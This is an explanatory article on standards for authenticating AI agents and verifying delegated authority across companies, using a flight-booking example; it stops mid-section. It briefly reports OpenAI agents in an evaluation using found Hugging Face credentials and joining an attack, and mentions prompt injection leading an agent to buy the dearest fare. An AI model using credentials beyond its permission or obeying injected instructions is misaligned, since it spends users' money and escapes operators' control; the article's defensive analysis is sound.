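# Interoperability standards and the verification of authority between AI agents

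## What one agent needs to know about another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, services or other agents, with limited human supervision. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of an agent instructed to arrange a holiday, which may search the web, compare flights and message an airline's agent to make the booking. When the two agents belong to different companies, the one receiving the message is dealing with an unfamiliar agent that asks it to disclose data, spend money or start a task, and claims that somebody else has approved the request. Work on agent identity and authorisation concerns how software can check such a claim.

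An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The relying party is the agent or service that must decide whether to accept another agent's request. It relies on credentials, which are signed or otherwise checkable statements that others have made about an agent, its principal or its permissions.

### Mara books a flight

Suppose Mara tells her assistant, an agent that a software company runs for her, to buy a plane ticket from Lisbon to Oslo for at most €600 within the next two hours. She allows it to delegate the job once. The assistant delegates it to a travel broker's agent, which asks an airline's agent to sell it a seat. Each of the three companies has its own keys, accounts and rules. In computer security, each is called a separate trust domain, which is the set of systems that one authority's keys and policies govern.

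The broker's agent receives a message that Mara wants a ticket. Anyone could have written it, so the broker's agent has to find out which agent sent it. Knowing only that the sender is "the assistant made by company X" isn't enough if that company has a million copies running. The broker's agent also has to find out whom the sender acts for, and confirm that it has the right Mara, since somebody will have to pay. It needs the terms of her permission (the route, the ceiling, the deadline, and the single handover), and it has to decide whether the request falls within them. Her permission covers a search for fares but not a hotel in Oslo, even if booking one would be sensible.

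The airline's agent must establish all of this too, with less information. It may have dealt with the broker often, but it has probably never dealt with Mara or the company behind her assistant, and it receives the permission second-hand, through a sequence of grants known as a delegation chain. If it can establish the terms, checking a request against them is simple. A €570 fare is within Mara's limit, but adding a €45 bag brings the total to €615, which exceeds it. A request that arrives five minutes after the deadline is invalid whatever the price. So is a request from a second broker to whom the first has passed the job, because Mara allowed only one handover and her assistant has already used it.

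Authentication establishes which party is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it asks. The airline can be certain that it is talking to the broker's agent and still have no grounds for charging Mara €615. South and colleagues add auditability, by which they mean that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them.

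Mara's assistant also needs to verify that the other agent is the broker's before sending her passport details. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim. Without mutual authentication, an impostor could file false claims in the hospital's name, and the insurer might reject valid ones because it could not be sure where they came from.

Their name for the arrangement that Mara needs is authenticated delegation. A user instructs an AI system to perform a task in such a way that third parties can verify three things:

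- the party they are dealing with is an AI agent;
- the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user;
- the user has granted it the permissions it needs for specific actions.

The phrase "third parties can verify" is important. If Mara types her card number and budget into the assistant's instructions, the budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. South and colleagues therefore advise against this and would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. The airline also cannot enforce a limit that exists only in a conversation between Mara and her assistant.

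The definition is weaker than Mara's case requires in one respect, because it establishes that the other party is an agent but not which agent it is. South and colleagues supply that separately, with an identifier for each agent. Otherwise the three conditions have held up fairly well. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave almost the same baseline at an industry conference in 2026: identify agents, distinguish them from people, and establish the delegation.

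### How a signature check works

Most of these checks rely on digital signatures. A program generates a pair of long numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the owner's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. A yes means that a holder of the private key signed this exact message. If a single character of the message changes, the answer is no. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-chosen private key from its public key with today's computers.

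Now suppose Mara signs a short text as her permission: "The agent whose public key is K may spend up to €600 on Lisbon–Oslo until 16:00 and may delegate once." In practice, her phone or an identity service would hold her key and sign when she taps "approve". Her assistant shows the signed text to the broker's agent, which proceeds roughly as follows.

1. It verifies the signature with Mara's public key. If somebody has turned €600 into €6,000 since Mara signed, the check fails here.
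2. It compares the request with the terms and with the clock.
3. It sends the assistant a fresh random number and asks for a signature on it. Only a holder of the private key that belongs to K can produce one, so a thief who has merely copied the permission gets no further.

Many systems leave out the last step. They use a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, without proof that the holder is its rightful owner. Anyone who steals the token can use it, as with a cloakroom ticket.

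Even in the full procedure, the mathematics ties the permission only to a key. The broker's agent must first learn from someone it already trusts that the key belongs to Mara.

### The ordinary case: one user, one application, one account

People have long delegated access to software, usually through OAuth 2.0, an internet standard defined in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Its stock example is a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. Before OAuth, she would have given the printing service her password. The service had to store the password, usually in readable form, and could reach everything in her account for as long as it liked. She could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. A break-in at the printing service exposed everything the password protected.

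OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and duration of access. There are four roles: the user, the application (the "client"), the site that holds the data (the "resource server") and an authorisation server that issues tokens. The printing service asks for access, preferably by sending the user to the authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the request. The printing service then receives a grant, which is a record of her approval. It sends the grant and proof of its identity to the authorisation server, which checks both and issues the token. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which validates it and releases the pictures. The token may be a reference that the site looks up, or it may contain the terms of access and a signature, much like Mara's text above.

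This already gives the broker's agent much of the information it needs, and South and colleagues think that an agent which reads a user's calendar could use this flow unchanged. For harder cases, they extend both the flow and OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that lets a service learn who the user is. Their design has three tokens. The first describes the user, as in an everyday login, and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the limits and expiry time, so that nobody can detach Mara's permission from Mara or attach it to a different assistant. The paper supports the design with use cases and legal analysis rather than measurements from a running system.

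In the photo example, the photo site already trusts the authorisation server, and the two may even be the same machine. The photo site therefore never has to evaluate a token from an unknown issuer. Hardt leaves the interaction between the two entirely outside the standard.

### What agents change

South and colleagues point out that OAuth was designed to let access continue after the user had gone offline. Her absence therefore does not fully explain why agents break it. With an agent, more remains undecided when she leaves. Programmers fixed in advance what the printing service does with its token, whereas an agent works out its next steps after the approval. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the identity practices of early agent deployments, Bill Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents may try several paths to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Calling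 the user back for each step is a poor remedy. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to the attack in which criminals send login prompts to a phone until its worn-down owner taps "approve". The original permission therefore has to cover actions that nobody listed in advance.

Handovers between agents are another problem, because OAuth's basic flow has a single client, and in Mara's booking one client engages another. If her assistant forwards its own token to the broker's agent, the airline receives a token issued to one agent from a different agent, and can't tell whether the token was handed over legitimately or stolen. Agents are also much easier to multiply than companies or employees. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, had planned to extend its existing risk framework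 to agents but ended up writing a separate one. Kantara's reasons included that an agent can exist for seconds or indefinitely, that anyone can copy it at scale, and that no standard process governs how it gets a credential.

Company boundaries can cause trouble even without a handover. For example, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had never asked for access, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and that it appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta replied that the details go into secure storage which the model never reads. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying line of text in their web requests. Muse sent none, but the line would probably have proved little, since any program can send it. The article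 is an opinion piece, but it seems right that employees can log in to a partner company's systems through agreed protocols, while no such protocol has gained adoption for agents.

The most common problem is that people give agents their own passwords. NIST says this practice has spread quickly among individuals and employees, which puts them in the same position as the photo site's users before OAuth. Developers equip agents with long-lived bearer tokens or API keys (fixed strings that give access to a service to any program that presents them), and often leave these in configuration files and logs. Neither kind of string proves who is using it. Other users run the agent inside their own account on their own computer, where it can do whatever they can do and its commands are logged as theirs. A company that serves consumers may then be unable to tell an agent from a human customer. If Mara's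 assistant logs in to the airline's website as Mara, authentication succeeds, but the airline doesn't learn that an agent is acting for her or that it has a €600 limit, and she can't later prove whether she bought the ticket herself.

The post gives no counts. It draws on conversations with industry and on public comments (Galluzzo put the responses at around 650), so "common" is the judgement of practitioners. One incident shows that poorly controlled credentials can lead to an attack. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. Around 700 of them joined the resulting attack, according to Biometric Update's account of an independent investigation. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of its operator. It also recommends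 short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens with proof of possession, for which standards already exist. Proof of possession serves the same purpose as the random-number step in Mara's case.

### Checking a stranger's credential

This remedy may be enough inside one company, because a single administrator can issue every credential and set every rule. NIST started with that case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first effort, though NIST has since decided to include consumer uses.

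Mara's airline cannot start with its own staff. It could sign a contract with each company that makes assistants, agree on a format and exchange keys, and large firms will no doubt do some of this. But if every pair made its own agreement, 40 makers of assistants and 500 airlines, hotels and brokers would need 20,000 agreements. The alternative is interoperability, which means that a relying party can check a stranger's credential without a prior agreement with its issuer. The airline's agent would read a permission from an assistant it had never dealt with, find the right public key, verify the signature and interpret "at most €600" as Mara meant it, including whether the limit covers taxes and the bag. The airline would not have to accept every credential it could check, and might reasonably refuse one from an issuer with no reputation.

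More thorough checks require an agent to disclose more about its user. For the airline to establish everything on its list, Mara's credential has to carry her identity, her assistant's identifier, her route, her deadline and her price ceiling. The ceiling alone is useful to a seller, because it shows that she would pay €600 for a seat on offer at €480. The airline and the broker can also store any of the information they can check. South and colleagues concede that in their own design the identity provider, which mediates the logins, could track an agent across services and build a profile of its user, so the verification system could also be used for surveillance.

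The records are also needed for accountability, so an engineer cannot simply delete them. Booth and colleagues want logs that link each action to the agent that took it, and they ask how to bind actions back to a human's authorisation. NIST's design principles of October 2026 go further and call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. If the airline does charge Mara €615, she will need such a trail to win the dispute. The relevant entry would show who asked, for whom, under what limit and at what minute, but it would also show that she was going to Oslo.

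## What an agent's identity refers to

When the broker's agent asks the airline for Mara's seat, its request may arrive under the name "booking-agent". That name could refer to a language model, a product, one running copy of the product, the brokerage, or Mara herself. Which one it refers to determines what the airline learns from the name and whom it can hold to which commitments.

| What the identifier names | In Mara's booking | What the airline learns | What it can hold someone to |
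|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the broker's agent | Published test results and known weaknesses | The developer's published claims about the model |
| Agent software | The broker's booking program, with its model, prompts and tools | How the product tends to behave, and its past incidents | The maker's claims about the product; the airline can refuse a faulty version |
| Running instance | The copy that handles Mara's request | What this copy has done so far | Nothing directly, but the airline can block the copy or trace a purchase to it |
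| Operator | The brokerage | Whom to contact, and who can switch the agent off | Contracts, refunds and the production of logs |
| Principal | Mara | Whose money and consent are involved | Payment, within the limits she set |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an instance to a particular aircraft. A design fault applies to every Boeing 747, but a maintenance history applies only to the one with a given tail number. Most existing software identifiers do not identify individual instances. An API token usually identifies a user or a device, and only at one service. A user account distinguishes Mara from other customers but not her agents from one another.

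### Two proposals for agent IDs

Chan and colleagues proposed that the companies running AI systems give every instance an ID. They define an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. They chose this level because two sessions with the same system can behave very differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The ID contains an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. It also contains or links to attributes such as the system's documentation, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

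The paper supports this with hypothetical cases. In one, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs would mainly save time. They recommend only limited experiments, in settings where agents move money or contact people. They would slow down agents without IDs instead of blocking them.

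A relying party can believe an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, its stated author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the author is trustworthy. Signatures and encryption protect against alteration and false authorship. It is harder to stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. The paper does not analyze whether the author is trustworthy or the attributes are accurate, which leaves a large gap. It reports that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation, so even an authenticated link to that document would have led to a description of an older model.

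The follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), proposes identity binding because agents are not legal entities and somebody else has to answer for them. A service authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep Mara's name private and release it only when needed, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

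The other addition is certification, which means issuing, checking and revoking claims about an instance. A certificate might state which tools the agent can access, how much autonomy its user has granted, or whether it deletes sensitive data after use. The agent's ID then contains its certificates and bound identities.

Certification looks like the weakest part. Nobody can yet verify some of the properties a counterparty would most like to know, and certifiers can be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. A 2009 analysis by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues also leave open how a counterparty can tell that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

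Since then, engineers have worked mainly on the identifiers. Much of this work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone may submit a draft there, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Its Web Bot Auth working group has taken over Meunier and Major's individual draft on signing web requests. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which a signing agent publishes its purpose, keys and expected request rate. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes instance identifiers and a record of which agent created which.

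Neither Meunier and Major nor McGuinness cites Chan's papers, so they may have reached similar ideas independently of Chan. The shared incident history has been taken up less, and Meunier and Major explicitly exclude any way for one website to pass its opinion of an agent to another. None of these drafts provides for certifying an agent's behaviour either.

### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adds rules on which parts an agent must sign and where the website can find the key. In Mara's case, the exchange would run as follows.

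1. The brokerage generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs a short text. It contains the airline's domain name, the brokerage's web address, the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which carry the signature, a list of what it covers, and the brokerage's web address.
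4. The airline's server looks up that address. Unless it already has a recent copy of the key file, it downloads one over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from the brokerage's domain.
5. The server picks the key with the matching fingerprint, verifies the signature and checks the expiry time. If everything is in order, it can log, limit or block the request under the brokerage's address.

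The airline and the brokerage need no earlier contact. A company that filters traffic for many websites can run the check for the airline, though this raises a separate question about gatekeepers. The method is clearly better than the identifying line of text that Amazon asks shopping agents to send, because any program can copy that line.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that web address signed the text. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. In the table's terms, the signature comes closest to naming the operator, but strictly it identifies whoever controls a web address. A dishonest operator can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

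The signature must cover the airline's domain but can leave out the page, the action and the content of the request. A proxy that sees the agent's signed search for fares could therefore attach the signature to a purchase from the same airline, and the signature would verify until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum life of 24 hours. An operator may also sign the action, the page and a digest of the content, but they don't require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages and computing a digest would slow down the rest. An airline that sells tickets this way ought to require a signature that covers all three. The protocol lets it reject a request and ask for a new signature, including one that covers a fresh random number.

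### Giving a running program a short-lived identity

Companies with large data centres have a similar problem internally, since thousands of running programs, known as workloads, call one another and each has to identify its callers. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed set of specifications for giving workloads identities, and the IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is standardising a more general version.

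*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies both to agents. This individual draft, written by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, is called AIMS, for Agent Identity Management System. It treats an agent as another workload, and the brokerage would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Its platform starts the agent. A provisioning service gathers evidence about what is running and where, and compares it with the brokerage's policy.
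2. If the evidence passes, the service assigns the agent exactly one identifier, such as spiffe://broker.example/booking/7f3a. The first part names the trust domain and the rest names the workload.
3. The service issues a signed credential that ties this identifier to a public key and soon expires. The agent's program keeps the private key.
4. The agent contacts another service. In the usual arrangement, known as mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key while they set up the encrypted connection. Where a proxy would interrupt that connection, the agent signs individual messages instead.
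5. The receiving service verifies the credential with the trust domain's public key and reads the identifier.
6. Before the credential expires, the agent asks for a new one, and the provisioning service can repeat its checks.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model the key that proves the agent's identity, because an attacker could trick the model into disclosing it. The identity therefore belongs to the program around the model.

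A successful check proves that the caller holds a key that the brokerage's own authority recently assigned to the named workload. This is stronger proof than a Web Bot Auth signature because the authority checked the program before issuing the credential, and because WIMSE's profile for signed web requests requires the signature to cover the action, the target and the content. One of SPIFFE's credential formats proves less because it is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use.

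The airline still has to decide whether to trust the brokerage's authority, and it has learnt nothing about Mara. To identify the user, Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth. The agent obtains an access token whose client identifier field names the agent and whose subject field names the user. At the IETF's WIMSE meeting in July 2026, Brian Campbell, a co-author of the AIMS draft, described OAuth as the tool to use outside a trust domain and WIMSE as the one to use within it. If he's right, the airline will mostly see OAuth tokens. The WIMSE credential formats were also unfinished in July, and the group hoped to complete them before its November meeting.

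### What attestation adds

The evidence in step 1 may include attestation, which is signed evidence about the software or hardware an agent runs on. In hardware-backed attestation, the machine computes a hash of the program as it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware signs this hash with a key the program cannot read, and a verifier compares it with the hash of the approved version. The brokerage can then refuse a credential to a modified copy of its agent, even if the copy runs under the right account.

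Much attestation is weaker than this. McGuinness distinguishes three sources:

- the platform's own control system, which vouches for the agents it started;
- hardware;
- an independent party, such as a company that attests the agents it runs on someone else's platform.

When a platform vouches for itself, McGuinness forbids services from treating its statement that an agent runs a particular model as independently verified.

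Attestation is good evidence that a program hasn't been tampered with, but even the best attestation reveals little about how a model will behave. A hash identifies a program, whereas a language model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. If a web page contains hidden instructions to buy the most expensive fare, the approved program may obey them, and its hash won't change. McGuinness makes the same point about his own proposal, which records which instance acted but doesn't make the action safe. A hash of the agent's program also may not cover the model, which in the AIMS design is a separate service that the agent calls. Someone could attest the model's files too, but Chan and colleagues note that meaningful guarantees about a system's behaviour are still a research problem.

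### Hard cases

A thief who copies the brokerage's private key can produce signatures as valid as the brokerage's own, whichever method the brokerage uses. Under Web Bot Auth, the brokerage can delete the key from its published file, but an airline will keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the file expires. The sample file in Meunier and Major's draft has a storage time of one day, twelve times Mara's two-hour window, and the draft defines no way to revoke a key sooner. A workload credential can expire much faster, and the thief would have to pass the provisioning check to renew it. Agents on users' own computers are more exposed. McGuinness points out that an attacker who has a user's login for the agent platform can obtain credentials for new instances in the user's name without stealing a key.

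An agent can also be forked, meaning copied along with its memory. If the agent handling Mara's request is forked into a thousand instances that all sign with the brokerage's one web key, the airline can't tell them apart. It can limit their total number of requests but can't pick out the copy that has gone wrong. If each instance has its own unrelated identifier, the airline can block any one of them, but a rule of one purchase per agent now allows a thousand purchases. Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each copy a new ID linked to their common ancestor, so that the airline can act on one copy or on all of them. A user can easily evade such links by pasting the old conversation into a new session, and the operator would have to compare its users' inputs to notice. The AIMS draft requires a unique identifier for every agent but doesn't specify whether two copies count as one agent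 or two.

An operator can also replace the model without changing any identifier. The brokerage's web address stays the same, and its workload identifier can too. Whether this is a defect depends on what the identifier is for. The brokerage owes Mara a refund whichever model it was running, so an identifier used for accountability should stay the same. Test results for the old model don't carry over to the new one, so an identifier used to predict behaviour should change. The system half of Chan and colleagues' identifier therefore changes when the model does.

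When an instance's model changes, McGuinness keeps the instance's identifier and requires the platform to issue new evidence that names the new model. The server that issues access tokens cannot detect a platform that skips this step, and tokens issued before the change still name the old model until they expire. Even when the platform complies, the evidence is incomplete because it names only the primary model, and an agent may send some of its work to other models.

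A sub-agent that runs for eight seconds will be gone before anyone disputes what it did. Its identifier is useful afterwards only if somebody has recorded what it referred to and has not given it to another agent. McGuinness prohibits such reuse. He also requires a sub-agent with its own access token to present its own evidence, and the token names the parent too, so a compromised agent can't hide its identity by creating a sub-agent. This holds only where the authorisation servers involved follow his rules. He adds no rules for a sub-agent that runs on another company's platform, which is the situation in Mara's booking.

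The broker's agent may also serve two principals, say Mara and a customer named Jonas. Its workload identifier is the same for both, so the airline has to learn the principal from each request's access token. In the AIMS scheme, the client identifier stays the same and the subject changes. The airline can then verify that Mara granted the permission, but it can't tell whether something Jonas wrote led the agent to use it. Chan and colleagues reduce this risk by defining an instance partly by its user, which would give Mara and Jonas separate instances. If the two instances later merged, for example to plan a joint trip, the merged instance would get a new ID with links to both.

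### Does a client identifier name software or an instance?

Hardt's OAuth standard had little need to distinguish a client, such as the printing service, from its running copies. McGuinness describes an agent platform that registers one client identifier and then runs a separate instance for each session or task. The platform's tokens all identify the same client, so a service can't block one misbehaving instance without blocking the whole platform. The blog post *client instances are actors not new clients* argues that an investigator needs to know which instance acted, with what key and on whose authority.

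Of the two main drafts, the one by Kasselman and colleagues puts the agent's own identity in the client identifier, while McGuinness's reserves that field for the platform and names the agent instance in a separate field for the acting party. His earlier *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a signed token to carry this information. McGuinness's approach seems better suited to short-lived agents, because a platform that starts thousands of them a day would otherwise create thousands of clients, and OAuth normally expects each client to register. However, it requires every service to read and act on an additional field.

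The OAuth working group discussed what an agent's identity refers to in June 2026. The IETF (2026) minutes record a proposal to use WIMSE identities for agents "and be done", followed by a note that an instance identifier is separate from an identifier for the class. In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the question in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the session examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. She admits that the field has often been imprecise about whether these identifiers name a piece of software or a particular instance of it, and gives the sub-agent as a case where the difference matters.

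Flanagan reports no decision. She doubts that every service needs the answer, because knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service may also be able to confirm that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it.

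## How authority is passed from one agent to the next

Before selling a ticket, the airline has to know what the broker's agent may do with Mara's money. That depends on both the permission Mara gave her assistant and the permission her assistant gave the broker's agent.

### What a grant contains

A grant is a permission that one party gives to another. It names both parties, usually by their public keys, and sets three terms:

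- *A*, the set of actions it permits, including limits such as a maximum price;
- *e*, the time at which it expires;
- *d*, the number of further handovers it allows.

In Mara's grant to her assistant, *A* contains a €599 ticket from Lisbon to Oslo but not a €615 one.

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a delegation chain may narrow authority but never widen it. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft for the IETF's WIMSE group, defines it as conferring no more authority than the giver holds. Number the grants in a chain from 1. Every later grant *n* must then satisfy

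*Aₙ* ⊆ *Aₙ₋₁*,  *eₙ* ≤ *eₙ₋₁*,  0 ≤ *dₙ* ≤ *dₙ₋₁* − 1.

The actions permitted at step *n* are a subset of those permitted at step *n* − 1, so the last agent in a chain of any length can do only what Mara permitted. Each grant expires no later than the one before it, and each handover reduces the number still allowed by one. The terms for her booking might be as follows.

| | Mara to her assistant | Her assistant to the broker's agent |
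|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Buy a Lisbon–Oslo ticket | Buy a Lisbon–Oslo ticket |
| Price ceiling | €600 | €550 |
| Expiry | 16:00 | 15:45 |
| Further handovers | 1 | 0 |

The assistant may have kept back €50 for the broker's fee. These terms limit each purchase and the length of the chain, but limiting total spending also requires a running total.

A relying party can apply the rule in two ways. It can compare each grant with the one before it and reject the chain if any grant is wider, or it can require the request to satisfy every grant, and so fall within *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Aₙ*. Suppose a faulty assistant gives the broker's agent a €700 ceiling when Mara's limit is €600. The airline would reject the whole chain under the first method and apply the €600 limit under the second. Both protect Mara's limit, but rejection seems safer because a grant that exceeds its predecessor suggests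 a bug or an attack.

### What the airline's agent has to check

At 14:30 the broker's agent asks for a €480 seat and a €45 bag, €525 in total, and sends both signed grants with the request. The airline's agent should make its checks in roughly the following order, so that it never relies on a value it has not verified.

1. Decide whether to trust the source that links Mara's public key to Mara.
2. Verify the signature on Mara's grant with that key.
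3. Read the assistant's public key from Mara's grant, and use it to verify the signature on the grant to the broker's agent. Without this link, anyone could attach a grant of their own to Mara's.
4. Confirm that both grants name Mara as the principal.
5. Confirm that Mara allowed the handover. She allowed one, and the chain contains one.
6. Compare the terms: €550 is below €600, 15:45 is before 16:00, the route is the same, and the number of remaining handovers has fallen from one to zero.
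7. Compare both expiry times with the clock.
8. Confirm that nobody has withdrawn either grant, using information that is recent enough.
9. Confirm, with a fresh random number, that the requesting agent holds the private key for the last grant.
10. Compare the request with the last grant. The route matches and €525 is below €550.
11. If either grant requires Mara to approve the purchase herself, look for her approval of this exact purchase.

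The €525 request passes. A €570 fare fails at step 10, even though Mara would have paid it, because her assistant gave the broker's agent less authority than the assistant itself had. If an attacker takes over the assistant and signs a €700 grant, the signature is genuine and only step 6 detects the problem.

Existing mechanisms mostly differ in who does this work.

### Token Exchange

In OAuth, an authorisation server can handle most of the transfer of authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a service that holds one token can trade it for another. In its example, the front end of a website receives a user's access token and needs to call a back-end service. The front end sends the token to the authorisation server, along with its own identifier and secret and the address of the back end. The server validates all of these and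 returns a new token that the front end can use at the back end for 60 seconds.

An exchange request always contains a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the new token will be used. It may also contain an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. Without an actor token, the result is impersonation, where the new token identifies only Mara and the airline can't tell the agent from her. If the request contains both, the server can issue a token that names Mara and the agent separately, which Jones and colleagues call delegation.

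The agent's name goes into a field called "act", for actor. When the job passes through several agents, the server puts one "act" field inside another. A simplified token for Mara's booking could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "Mara",
  "aud": "airline booking service",
  "scope": "book-flight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "broker's agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "Mara's assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

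The outermost "act" field names the current actor, and the fields nested inside it name earlier actors, with the earliest in the innermost field. Jones and colleagues require the airline to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the airline may record that Mara's assistant took part, but it must not use that entry to grant or refuse access.

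The nested entries would be poor evidence because they contain identities but no price limits, expiry times or signatures of their own. The airline could not use them to repeat steps 3 to 6, so it has to trust that the server made those checks before signing the token.

Under the standard, a token can contain a "may_act" field, which names a party that may act for the user. Mara's token could name the broker's agent there, and the server would check for that name before making the exchange. However, the field names a particular party rather than counting handovers, so Mara's side would have to know the broker in advance.

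The standard doesn't guarantee attenuation. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the trust model to each deployment. A badly configured server could turn a €550 limit into €650, and the airline would still see a valid signature. It is also up to each deployment whether the server authenticates the agent that asks for an exchange. If the server doesn't, a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others.

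Several drafts try to make the chain itself verifiable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating a delegation path across successive exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the actors are only declared or also verified. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent the actor.

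### From a company login to another company's data

Token Exchange becomes more useful between companies if both already trust the same login service. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft of the IETF's OAuth group, defines a grant, known as an ID-JAG, that relies on this shared trust. In the draft's example, a company called Acme uses a wiki and a chat application from different vendors, and its employees log in to both through Acme's identity provider. The wiki needs to show an employee's chat messages.

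1. The employee logs in to the wiki through Acme's identity provider. The wiki receives an identity token, a signed statement about who she is, addressed to the wiki.
2. The wiki sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant to read her messages in the chat application.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the identity token to this same wiki. It then applies the rules that Acme's administrator has set, and may allow less than the wiki asked for.
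4. It signs an ID-JAG, which names the employee, the wiki, the permitted scope and a single recipient, the chat vendor's authorisation server. In the draft's example it lasts 300 seconds.
5. The wiki authenticates itself to the chat vendor's server and presents the ID-JAG. The server checks the signature, the recipient and the expiry time, and confirms that the grant names the client that presented it. It can narrow the scope again or refuse.
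6. The server issues its own access token, which lasts 86,400 seconds (24 hours) in the example. The wiki uses it to fetch the messages.

The employee never sees a consent screen because the administrator's rules take the place of her consent. The chat vendor keeps control of its own access tokens, and the service that holds the messages needs no information about Acme's identity provider. An ID-JAG can also contain structured terms instead of one-word scopes. This would matter to Mara because a label such as "book-flight" doesn't give a server enough information to check that €550 is under a €600 limit.

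The draft's use cases include AI agents that use external tools. The method could also work for consumers whose services share a login provider. Mara's assistant might reach the airline this way if she logs in to the assistant and the airline through the same account.

With the broker added, Mara's assistant can't just forward her ID-JAG, because Parecki and colleagues forbid anyone to reuse one at a different authorisation server further along the chain. The broker's agent would need a new one, but the identity provider issues an ID-JAG only to the application for which it issued the identity token. Mara would therefore have to log in to the broker as well, or the companies would need some other mechanism for that step.

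The draft also leaves open how to represent an agent that acts for the user. A client may send an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues define no rules for processing it. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. An extension would have to define how the server verifies that the user, client and agent are associated.

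### Macaroons

In both OAuth methods, an agent that wants to pass on less authority has to ask a server for a new token. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) considers this suitable for centrally managed systems. It simplifies policy and revocation but adds some delay. For looser networks of agents, South points to tokens that their holders can narrow offline, particularly macaroons and Biscuit.

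Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short tag. Only someone with the key can produce a valid tag or check one by computing it again and comparing the two, and the tag does not reveal the key.

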